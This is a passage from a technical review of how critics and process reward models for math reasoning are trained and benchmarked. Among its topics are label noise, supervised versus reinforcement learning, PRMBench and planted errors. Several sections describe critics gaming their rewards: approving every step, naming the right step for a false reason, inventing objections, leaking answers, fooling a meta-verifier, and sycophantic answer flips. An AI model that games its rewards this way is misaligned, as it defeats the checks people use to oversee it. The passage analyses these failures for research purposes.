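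In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. With the at-least-one rule, the labels were right for only 61% to 67% of the steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The researchers then had another model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step, and no longer counted those that did as successes for that step. This raised the accuracy to only 67% to 71%. The check also can't detect errors that a continuation hides without correcting them.

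Xie and colleagues used the labels to train a PRM. In one of their examples, a solution for the prime factors of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on the original labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, while the same model trained on the corrected labels gave it 42.6. In another example, the first PRM gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number to 23, and the second gave it 90.6.

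The researchers then used the PRM to revise its own training data. Wherever its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process with smaller thresholds. Its results on human-labelled ProcessBench solutions improved, although this method could entrench a model's own mistakes. The accuracies below are averages over the four subsets, calculated from the published figures.

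| Training labels | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight continuations succeeds | 20 | 71 | 30.4 |
| Repaired errors removed | 35 | 72 | 44.3 |
| Repaired errors removed, labels revised by the PRM | 47 | 74 | 57.4 |

(The published accuracies imply a balanced F1 of about 47 rather than 44.3 in the second row.) Almost all the improvement comes from finding more errors. One would expect this if training on the original labels had led the PRM to accept errors that a capable model can repair.

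These were supervised classifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure what cleaner labels would do for a critic trained by reinforcement learning. StepWiser, by Xiong and colleagues, gives some evidence on that by comparing the at-least-one rule with rules based on whether a step makes success less likely, using 16 continuations per step. Suppose ten continuations succeed when started before a step and five when started after it. The step is correct under the first rule but faulty under a ratio rule with a threshold of 0.7, because the ratio is 0.5. With reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter critic scored 53.8 on ProcessBench under the first rule, 60.5 under the ratio rule, and 61.9 under a third rule that combines the success rate with the change in it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

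Relative rules have their own weakness, because a correct step can lower the success rate by committing the solution to a harder method. They also take a lot of computation. Labelling the training data for the larger StepWiser critic took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, compared with five days for the reinforcement learning.

DeepCritic uses a stricter rule for its automatic labels. It marks a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from all later steps fails, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. It discards faulty solutions that do not fit this pattern. The rule avoids many doubtful labels, but it leaves out errors that the sampling model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could often repair.

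### What supervised training gives and what reinforcement learning adds

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a critic on examples of good critiques. DeepCritic makes it possible to separate the effects of the two stages. Its base model, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes critiques that mostly restate a step and then approve it.

To create better examples, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solutions from PRM800K and had it critique one step at a time. The model then wrote a second critique of each step, either checking the step by another method or looking for flaws in the first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if all the second verdicts matched the human labels, and Qwen then merged each pair of critiques into one. In the final set, the first critique had wrongly approved 565 of the 4,100 faulty steps, so many examples show a second critique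 correcting the first. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from about 4,500 of these long critiques before reinforcement learning began.

The table shows the ProcessBench results that DeepCritic reports for its own critics and several prompted models. Each model had one attempt per solution. The figures are averages over the four subsets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
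|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the base model) | 21 | 84 | 32.7 |
| After supervised training on long critiques | 38 | 83 | 52.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 52 | 76 | 61.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 56 | 81 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (chat) | 37 | 95 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 43 | 90 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 48 | 85 | 61.3 |

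Supervised training produced more than half of the total gain in balanced F1, bringing the small model level with the 72-billion-parameter model that had written its examples. Reinforcement learning with human labels then added about 14 points. Each stage raised the share of errors located by about 18 points without causing many more false alarms.

Reinforcement learning with automatic labels helped less than with human labels and led the critic to reject more correct solutions. Label noise is one possible reason. But the automatic set also had only 14,200 labels, about a third as many as the human set, and covered different problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference noise caused.

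StepWiser seems to contradict DeepCritic about the value of supervised training. Xiong and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using the ratio rule for the labels. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench for critics that judge a solution part by part.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, verdict only | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 23.1 | – |
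| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

At the smaller size, 1.5 billion parameters, supervised training on written critiques was no better than training a plain classifier, and reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the improvement. A model this small may not reason well enough for its written checks to help much. At the larger size, reinforcement learning added about 12 points and written reasoning added about 13 more.

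The two studies used very different supervised critiques, which probably explains much of the conflict. DeepCritic's came from a model ten times larger and included a second look at every step. Xiong and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which a model writes many critiques and the researchers keep those with the right verdict. This can make a model more often write the good critiques it is already capable of, but it doesn't supply the better ones a stronger teacher would write.

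ThinkPRM and GenPRM, both from 2025, also write out their reasoning before they score a step. According to Xiong and colleagues, both learned through offline rejection sampling, so their training was supervised, without reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues argue that such training soon stops improving. They cite a loss curve that levelled off early and the low score of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, but neither is a direct test of ThinkPRM or GenPRM.

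A supervised model can also beat the critics trained by reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier that writes no reasoning, averages 73.5 on ProcessBench. DeepCritic and StepWiser both score lower. The classifier started from a model specialised in mathematics and learned from about 1.5 million samples with extra filtering of the labels. A model can therefore score well on short solutions without reinforcement learning. Classifiers may transfer less well to harder material, though, since the 72-billion-parameter version did far worse on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench.

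### Rewards that use only the final answer

Some critics learn from even less information. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 both to solve problems and to judge its own steps. After each step, the model writes a short critique and a score of 1 or 0.

GPT-5 wrote the critiques for the supervised stage. Xu and colleagues discarded a trace if GPT-5's verdict on the final answer disagreed with an automatic check, or if the trace was too long or badly formatted. About half of the 10,000 traces remained. A trace with a bad critique in the middle can still pass this filter if its verdict on the final answer is right.

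In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earns one reward for a correct answer, a small one for keeping to the format, and one for its critiques. The critique reward is 1 if the model's verdict on its own final answer is correct, whatever it said about the earlier steps. This reward trains only the critique text, so that it doesn't interfere with how the model solves problems. Training compares eight different solutions to a problem, each with its own critiques, whereas DeepCritic compares eight critiques of the same solution. A critique may therefore score higher than the others only because its solution was easier to judge.

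The next table gives the accuracy of the step verdicts, averaged over five sets of problems, with GPT-5-mini's labels as the standard.

| Training | Faulty steps rejected (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 31.1 | 94.3 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 31.6 | 93.9 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 57.3 | 85.1 | 67.4 |

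Rewarding the model for correct answers barely improved its checking. Adding the critique reward raised the score by 21 points, although the reward depended on a single verdict per trace. Some of this gain came from the model flagging more steps, as the share it flagged doubled from 11% to 23%. But more flagging can't explain the whole gain, because if the version without the critique reward had also rejected some of its accepted steps at random, its balanced F1 would have peaked at about 58.

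The score of 67.4 doesn't show that this model matches DeepCritic, because it measures verdicts on all steps, in traces of about 250 short steps labelled by GPT-5-mini. About half of the steps the model flagged as faulty were correct by those labels. On the AIME problems, replacing GPT-5-mini's labels with Opus's hardly changed the score (71.0 and 71.4). Xu and colleagues also tried to run ProcessBench, but the model was too small to give step numbers reliably in the required format. They trained the model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

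Other attempts to train a critic without step labels have had mixed results. RL-TANGO, a 2025 system that trains a solver and a critic together, rewards the critic only for its verdict on the whole solution. Xiong and colleagues report that RL-TANGO scored 43.9 on ProcessBench and StepWiser scored 61.9, though both critics started from the same family of 7-billion-parameter models. But the two critics in *RefCritic* (2025), also trained without step labels, averaged 68 and 77.

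| Critic | Base model | Labels for reinforcement learning | What earns the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepCritic* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human | Right step number | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| *DeepCritic* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Continuations | Right step number | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| StepWiser (Xiong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Continuations | Right verdict on one part | 39.7 (a supervised classifier) | 61.9 |
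| Stepwise Think-Critique (Xu and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Final answer | Right verdict on the answer | 45.9 | 67.4 |

The first three rows give balanced F1 on ProcessBench, and the last gives balanced F1 over all steps on Xu and colleagues' own test.

### Earning the reward without finding the error

A critic can often earn a high reward by approving every step. In one of StepWiser's training sets, 70.2% of the steps were labeled "correct", so a critic that approved every step would have been right 70.2% of the time. Each correct step in the data pushes an undecided critic towards approval and each faulty step pushes it towards rejection, so the critic drifts towards approval when correct steps outnumber faulty ones.

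Xiong and colleagues prevent this by discarding steps from the larger class until the two classes are the same size. Always giving the same verdict then earns a reward only half the time. Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter critic's score on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9. It accepted more of the correct solutions but located far fewer of the errors. Removing the written reasoning also lowered the score to 47.9, but that critic got worse at recognising both correct and faulty steps.

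The risk of rewarding a constant answer is less obvious when the critic must give a step number. Suppose 30% of the training solutions are correct and the errors in the other 70% are spread evenly over ten steps. Always answering "no error" earns a reward 30% of the time, while always naming the same step earns one only 7% of the time. "No error" is therefore the best constant answer, even though most of the solutions are faulty.

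Raising the reward for locating an error has no effect in the basic form of GRPO, because all the critiques in a group concern the same trace. If the reward for a right answer on a faulty trace rises from 1 to 3, the standard deviation and the differences from the group mean both triple, so the advantages stay the same. A developer has to change the mix of traces instead, or give faulty traces more weight after calculating the advantages.

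Supervised training can cause the same bias. After supervised training, Xu and colleagues' model called only 4% of its final answers wrong, although 27% were. With the critique reward, it called 21% wrong, when 29% were. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not exploiting the reward by always giving the same verdict.

Balanced data does not prevent critiques from giving the right step number for a bad reason. The opening example in *DeepCritic* may include such a critique. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. Step 1 calls the first integer *x* and correctly gives the sum as 4*x* + 12. Step 2 sets this equal to *y*² and claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model approves the step, but the trained critic rejects it, arguing that *y* only has to be even. The researchers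 present this rejection as a success.

But the claim in step 2 is true. If *y* = 2*k*, then *x* = *k*² − 3. Since *x* is even, *k* must be odd, so 2(*k* − 1) and 2(*k* + 1) are both divisible by 4. The critic did not use the fact that *x* is even. An annotator could still mark step 2 as faulty because it is not adequately justified, and a critic that answered "2" would then earn the full reward despite its false argument.

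### Trained critics and larger reasoning models

DeepCritic's best critic beats GPT-4o by eight points on ProcessBench when both use DeepCritic's prompt. It beats R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size that wasn't trained as a critic, by five points. With a majority vote over eight attempts, it scores 69.9, and its lead over the distilled model shrinks to about one point. StepWiser's critic scores 61.9, about the same as the distilled model's single attempt. For a small model, then, learning to reason at length from R1's outputs helps with checking nearly as much as training on the checking task.

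Larger reasoning models do much better with prompting alone. On ProcessBench, o1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and the 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1 scored between about 81 and 88, while the stronger RefCritic model scored 77. The prompts and the number of attempts vary between these results, but that probably doesn't explain differences of 10 to 20 points. Reinforcement learning might also improve a large reasoning model's checking, but these experiments with small models can't show by how much.

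A small critic costs less to run and can help a larger model. In DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a critic checked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's solutions to 500 MATH problems, and the larger model revised the solutions the critic rejected. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%, as the revisions corrected 7.0% of the solutions and turned 2.0% from correct to incorrect. When the same 7-billion-parameter model served as the critic without this training, accuracy fell to 76.2%. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the critic, accuracy reached 83.4%, but that model often did not follow the instruction to stop at the first error and went on to solve the problem, so its critiques gave away the answer.

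DeepCritic and StepWiser trained and tested their critics on fairly short solutions. DeepCritic left out solutions with too many steps because the critiques would have exceeded its length limit. StepWiser didn't use traces from reasoning models, which often have more than 150 steps when divided at blank lines. Labelling one such trace with 16 continuations per step would take at least 2,400.

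## Training critics to explain the error

A critic rewarded only for its step number or verdict, as in DeepCritic and StepWiser, can earn the full reward with a false explanation.

When a critic is rewarded only for giving the number of the wrong step, training can reinforce false explanations along with true ones. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) includes a solution to a problem that asks how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours, if Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes per lawn and Shawn takes 24. Step 3 divides 120 minutes by each person's time to get 2.5, 2.5 and 5, but then rounds each 2.5 down to 2, so the total is 9 instead of 10. One critic might answer "3" because of the rounding, and another might answer "3" but claim that 120 / 24 is 6. Both would receive the same reward, even though the second critic's explanation is false.

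Asking for a step number gives some protection against invented objections. If a critic invents an objection to a ten-step solution and picks the step at random, it names the right step only about one time in ten. When the reward depends only on the verdict, any invented objection to a faulty solution earns the reward.

### How often the reason is wrong

On MR-GSM8K, if a model rejects a faulty solution and correctly names the step with the error, a person or another model compares the first model's explanation with the experts'. The last column below is calculated from the figures Zeng and colleagues report.

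| Model | Errors located (%) | Errors located and correctly explained (%) | Correct locations with a wrong reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48.8 | 46.3 | 5 |
| Llama3-70B | 38.9 | 32.7 | 16 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 32.9 | 18.0 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.6 | 20.3 | 34 |
| Llama3-8B | 29.1 | 15.0 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.2 | 11.3 | 34 |

Location scores make the weaker models look better than they are. Phi3, with 3.8 billion parameters, located more errors than DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion, but correctly explained fewer. Phi3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-8B also rejected more than 80% of the correct solutions, so some of their correct locations were probably guesses. Guessing can't fully account for the gap between locating and explaining errors, because Claude 3 Haiku accepted 70% of the correct solutions and still gave a wrong reason for a third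 of its correct locations.

These are all chat models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how often reasoning models give wrong reasons. GPT-4-Turbo's 5% may also be too low if a GPT-4 model graded its explanations, although Zeng and colleagues report that overall scores from GPT-4 grading closely matched those from manual grading.

Tang and colleagues had graduate students read Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's critiques of solutions to 100 MATH problems. The critiques reached the right verdict in 81.3% of cases, but in 26.0% of all cases the verdict was right and the analysis was poor, either because it missed the true error or because it found fault with a step in a correct solution. About 32% of the right verdicts therefore came with a poor analysis. That percentage is a share of right verdicts, not of correctly located errors.

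Newer models can also reach a correct verdict without checking the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge reads arguments from a model that proposes an answer and sometimes from a critic. The reasoning model gpt-oss checked the answer itself when it could not rely on agreement between the two. When it saw opening statements from both, it took shortcuts, even in cases where its verdict was correct. The Qwen3.5 judges checked the answer themselves for nearly every verdict they got right.

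Some recent tests still give full credit for locating an error even when the explanation is wrong. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the strict grader for errors in mathematics papers accepts a report if it names the right theorem or other numbered result, regardless of what error the report describes.

### Rewarding a successful revision

The researchers behind *RefCritic* first trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model. Its verdicts on solutions to AIME 2025 problems became much more accurate, rising from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original Qwen model revised its solutions with the help of these critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The researchers found that right verdicts often rested on flawed or superficial reasoning, and that many suggestions were too vague to use. (The 80.6% is also less impressive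 than it looks. With so few right answers, a critic that rejected everything would be right about 86% of the time, if the test used Qwen's usual mix of answers.)

They then added a reward for critiques that lead to better solutions. Training repeats four steps:

1. A solver writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer.
2. The critic writes a long analysis, a verdict and suggestions for a revision.
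3. The critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the program's check.
4. If the solution is wrong and the critic rejected it, the solver writes eight revisions using the suggestions. The critic earns a second reward equal to the share of revisions that reach the right answer.

If three of the eight revisions succeed, the critic's reward is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. The reward is 1 if none succeed, and 0 if the critic approves the wrong solution. Revisions take a lot of compute, so the first 600 updates use only the verdict reward, and the last 300 also use the revision reward.

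On ProcessBench, this training raised the Qwen model's average balanced F1 from 49.7 to 68.0. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Neither critic was trained on step labels or trained to give a step number, so another model extracted the number from each critique. DeepCritic, which was trained on step labels, scored 65.6 in the same comparison, but it is half the size.

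The ProcessBench results cover only the finished critics, so they don't show how much the revision reward contributed. The Qwen critic's average critique also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during training, and longer checking could account for much of the gain.

A separate experiment does isolate the revision reward, though it measures the accuracy of Qwen's answers after one revision instead of error location.

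| Critic | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised training only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The verdict reward alone produced most of the improvement, even though it did not measure whether a critique was useful. Adding the revision reward raised scores by another one to two points. For the distilled model, the final stage, which used both rewards, added about one point on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two tests.

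Both rewards also treat a solution as correct if its final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of the 154 traces with a right answer contained a real reasoning error. A critic that rejected one of these traces because of that error would lose the verdict reward.

### Rewarding the change from one answer to the next

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train a model to respond to criticism of its own answers. The model answers a science question and then receives a message that challenges the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check. The message comes from a template and contains no information about the question. The model answers again, and a judge marks both answers. The reward depends on the change:

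| First answer | Second answer | Name in ReCrit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the second answer would be the same for the first two cases, and the same for the last two. It could therefore encourage a model to change its answers more often without teaching it when a change is justified.

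These weights give a larger reward for correcting an answer than for getting it right from the start, which could teach a model to begin with a wrong answer. ReCrit limits this risk by applying the training mainly to the second response. On average, the accuracy of first answers fell by about one point in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and rose by about one point in a 9-billion-parameter one.

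The tests covered chemistry, biomedical research and earth science. Average accuracy after the message rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. In these results, a separate model read the question and the candidate answers, reasoned briefly and chose the final answer. Without this step, the larger model reached 53.0%. It corrected 8.1% of its answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong. Rewarding only the second answer left accuracy at 45.0%, so distinguishing the four cases made a large difference.

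ReCrit scores the model's answers, not whether it locates its errors. In one example, the model's first answer is that a molecule with a cage of eight carbon atoms gives three peaks in a carbon NMR spectrum. When asked to check this, it identifies four kinds of carbon in the cage and a fifth in the attached acid groups, and correctly answers five. The model explains its mistake, but it would have earned the same reward for solving the problem again without examining its first answer.

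### What a successful revision proves

The same uncertainty affects RefCritic. Its second reward credits the critique when a revision succeeds, but the solver may not have needed it. The solver sees the problem again, is told that its first answer was wrong and gets eight more attempts. A critique can also help by giving away the answer without identifying the error. RefCritic filtered the supervised examples to remove critiques that risked this, but the reward doesn't penalise it.

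In training, critiques that leak the answer are a more serious problem than a solver that can succeed without help. RefCritic compares eight critiques of the same solution. If the solver can succeed half the time on its own, every critique that rejects the solution benefits equally. The reward would be noisy, since the success rate over eight revisions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, but it wouldn't favour bad critiques over good ones. A critique that gives away the answer, however, has an advantage over one that only explains the error.

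A model's ability to solve the problem unaided matters much more when critiques are judged by whether the revision succeeds. RealCritic judges critiques this way, and the same model writes both the critique and the correction. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could ignore the original solution and solve the problem afresh. They reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% criticised first and then corrected, as required. But a model can follow this procedure and still get the correction by solving the problem afresh.

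Their results leave that possibility open. Given only wrong solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached the right answer 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 64.0% when it solved problems from scratch. Two other chat models also did worse on all eight datasets when given wrong solutions. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but the models' ability to solve problems seems more than enough to explain their corrections.

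A controlled experiment would give one solver the same wrong solutions and the same number of attempts, and vary only what it reads:

- a statement that the solution is wrong
- the number of the faulty step
- the full critique
- the right step number with a false explanation

The full critique would add nothing if it did no better than the bare statement. If the false explanation worked as well as the true one, the solver would be using only the error's location.

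*RefCritic* reports no results for revision with an empty critique, but its supervised critic partly serves as that control. The critic probably rejected most of Qwen's wrong solutions, yet revision raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2025 by only 0.6 points, so simply trying again did little for this solver. The later gains probably came from more useful critiques, leaked answers or fewer rejections of correct solutions. The jury experiment by Wang and colleagues covers another part of the control: descriptions of the errors helped more than step numbers alone.

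ReCrit's uninformative messages are in effect empty critiques. Before training, the smaller Qwen3.5 model corrected a wrong answer on at most 1% of the questions in each test. After training, and with the extra model choosing the final answer, it did so on 17% to 23%. Even an empty critique would often appear to work with a solver like this, so researchers would have to repeat the control for each solver they use.

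### Checking the objections themselves

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoid this problem by judging a critic's objections directly. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to a mathematician's:

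score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all the reported defects are false and 0.5 if only some are real. It gets 1 if they are all real, the proof is described accurately and the score fits the defects. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The verifier's new reward is its reward for the score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, as long as the verifier keeps to the required format.

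Suppose the correct score for a proof is 0.5. A verifier that gives 0.5 and finds the real gap earns a reward of 1 × 1 = 1. One that gives 0.5 but invents every objection earns 1 × 0 = 0. One that finds no problem and gives the proof a 1 earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors. Missing a minor error therefore earns a higher reward than inventing one. If the correct score is 0, giving the proof a 1 earns 0.

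With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores were as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward. The verifier may have learned to write objections that the meta-verifier rates highly even when they are wrong, which was also a risk with CriticGPT's reward. Expert ratings from before and after the change would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

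Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and repeated checks decided by majority whether the objections in each analysis were valid. A proof got the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough analyses with that score passed these checks, and a score of 1 if the checks upheld no objection. The researchers discarded the other proofs or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no agreement rate. The labels score whole proofs, and the verifier describes problems in prose without having to name the first faulty step, so none of these results measures how accurately it locates errors.

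## Errors planted to look plausible

DeepSeek needed experts to judge its verifier's explanations, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with each proof. A researcher who plants an error in a correct trace knows where it is and what it is. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on code with planted bugs, and Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in Olympiad proofs to test graders. Researchers can also change the kind of error while keeping the rest of the trace the same, and give the checker the original traces to measure how often it raises false alarms.

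A planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. A model that makes a mistake usually carries the wrong value forward, so its later steps agree with the error. If a researcher changes only one step, the later steps still use the right value, and a checker can notice the contradiction without following the mathematics. But one changed digit in a very long trace may be harder to notice than most natural errors if it affects nothing else. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses natural errors in physics solutions partly because planted ones may not resemble the mistakes models make.

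To test PRMs, *EST-PRM* (2026) used Llama-3-70B to insert a calculation error, a reversed inference or a flipped sign in the middle of correct solutions. In a manual review of 200 corrupted solutions, 98% kept the original style, so a change of style would rarely reveal the error. However, every corrupted solution that passed the review also reached a wrong answer, so a checker could reject it for its answer without finding the error.

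### PRMBench

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on many kinds of planted fault. They took solutions from PRM800K in which every step was correct and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of fault. After an automatic filter removed badly structured outputs, five volunteers examined 10% of the dataset. They judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so as many as 8% of the test cases may be flawed. PRMBench has 6,216 solutions, averaging 13.4 steps, and 83,456 step labels.

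The faults fall into three groups:

- Simplicity covers steps that add nothing. They are either redundant or circular, returning to an earlier point in the argument.
- Soundness covers false steps. A step may contradict known facts (empirical soundness), contradict another step (step consistency), use a rule where it doesn't apply (domain consistency) or state something false with great confidence (confidence invariance).
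- Sensitivity covers missing conditions (prerequisite sensitivity) and statements altered so slightly that they still look right (deception resistance). It also includes correct solutions by other methods, written by QwQ, which test for false alarms (multi-solution consistency).

PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising faulty steps and one for recognising correct ones. Random guessing scores about 50. The last column gives the results of three volunteers on a sample of 450 solutions.

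| Test | o1-mini (reasoning) | R1 (reasoning) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (chat) | GPT-4o (chat) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity: redundancy | 65.6 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 57.0 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Simplicity: circular logic | 63.7 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Soundness: empirical soundness | 74.5 | 68.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
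| Soundness: step consistency | 67.7 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Soundness: domain consistency | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Soundness: confidence invariance | 72.3 | 75.4 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Sensitivity: missing conditions | 61.8 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Sensitivity: deception | 64.8 | 68.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
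| Sensitivity: other correct solutions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 68.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 83.8 |

o1-mini led GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but leads by only two here. To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini and R1 on just 394 solutions, or about 48 for most kinds of fault, so small differences in their columns mean little. GPT-4o also planted the errors, which may make it more likely to agree with the labels.

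Redundancy comes closest to separating reasoning models from the rest. The three reasoning models in the table score between 63.0 and 68.5, compared with 57.0 for GPT-4o and 50.4 for the PRM. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, a chat model, scores 67.2. Redundancy also isn't really an error, and PRMs probably do badly on it because they learn to reward correct steps, which redundant steps are.

The two Gemini models make a closer comparison. The thinking version scores about five points higher on circular logic, contradictions, misapplied rules and confident falsehoods, and slightly lower on missing conditions and deceptive statements. QwQ-32B-Preview beats the chat model Qwen2.5-Math-72B by nine or ten points on those last two categories, but the models differ in size and specialisation. Two models distilled from R1 score only 52.6 and 57.5 overall.

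The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. GPT-4o accepts 82.9% of correct steps and rejects 58.2% of faulty ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepts 89.0% and rejects 49.8%. By balanced F1 over steps, GPT-4o would lead by about 68 to 64. Some PRMs approve most steps, including faulty ones. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepts 95.5% of correct steps but rejects only 21.2% of faulty ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this tendency partly to the surplus of correct steps in training data. Xiong and colleagues removed that surplus from their critic's training data.

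Some of PRMBench's labels are questionable. One published example asks for the product of 1 + cos(π/8), 1 + cos(3π/8), 1 + cos(5π/8) and 1 + cos(7π/8), which is 1/8. GPT-4o inserted steps that use the formula for the sum of two sines, but the solution then abandons that approach and still gives 1/8. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as faulty, but step 9 is a true identity and step 11 applies it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost credit for accepting steps 9 and 11, although it also wrongly accepted step 12. GPT-4o agreed with 15 of the 16 labels. The solution's last line refers to "the mistake", a clue that few natural traces would contain.

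### Measuring plausibility

An error's plausibility has to be measured independently of the checkers being tested. If "plausible" meant only that models miss an error, it would be circular to say that models miss plausible errors.

One option is to ask how likely a separate language model finds the faulty step. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token, given everything before it. For a step of *n* tokens, the average surprise is

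surprise = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over the tokens

A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the faulty step and the original correct step. Suppose the two versions differ in one token, and the correct token has a probability of 0.6. If the faulty token has a probability of 0.3, the error looks plausible. If its probability is 0.0001, the error looks implausible. This measure doesn't distinguish errors from unusual but valid steps, since the model may assign a low probability to both.

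Another measure is how often people miss the error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same image explanations that had something left out, contradicted or made up. Omissions were the hardest to spot for both people and models.

The simplest measure of plausibility is whether the trace still reaches the right answer. This is easy to check, but an obvious mistake passes as plausible if a second mistake cancels it. Different measures can also disagree about the same error. For example, a changed digit may be very improbable given the lines around it, yet people may read past it as a typo.

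### Wording, tone and length

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) compared the reasoning model o4-mini with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. (DeepSeek-V3.1 has an optional thinking mode, which the default settings probably left off.) The study used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but didn't follow from the earlier steps. The other steps stayed the same.

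In one task, the checkers saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the faulty step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms. The last column is calculated from their figures.

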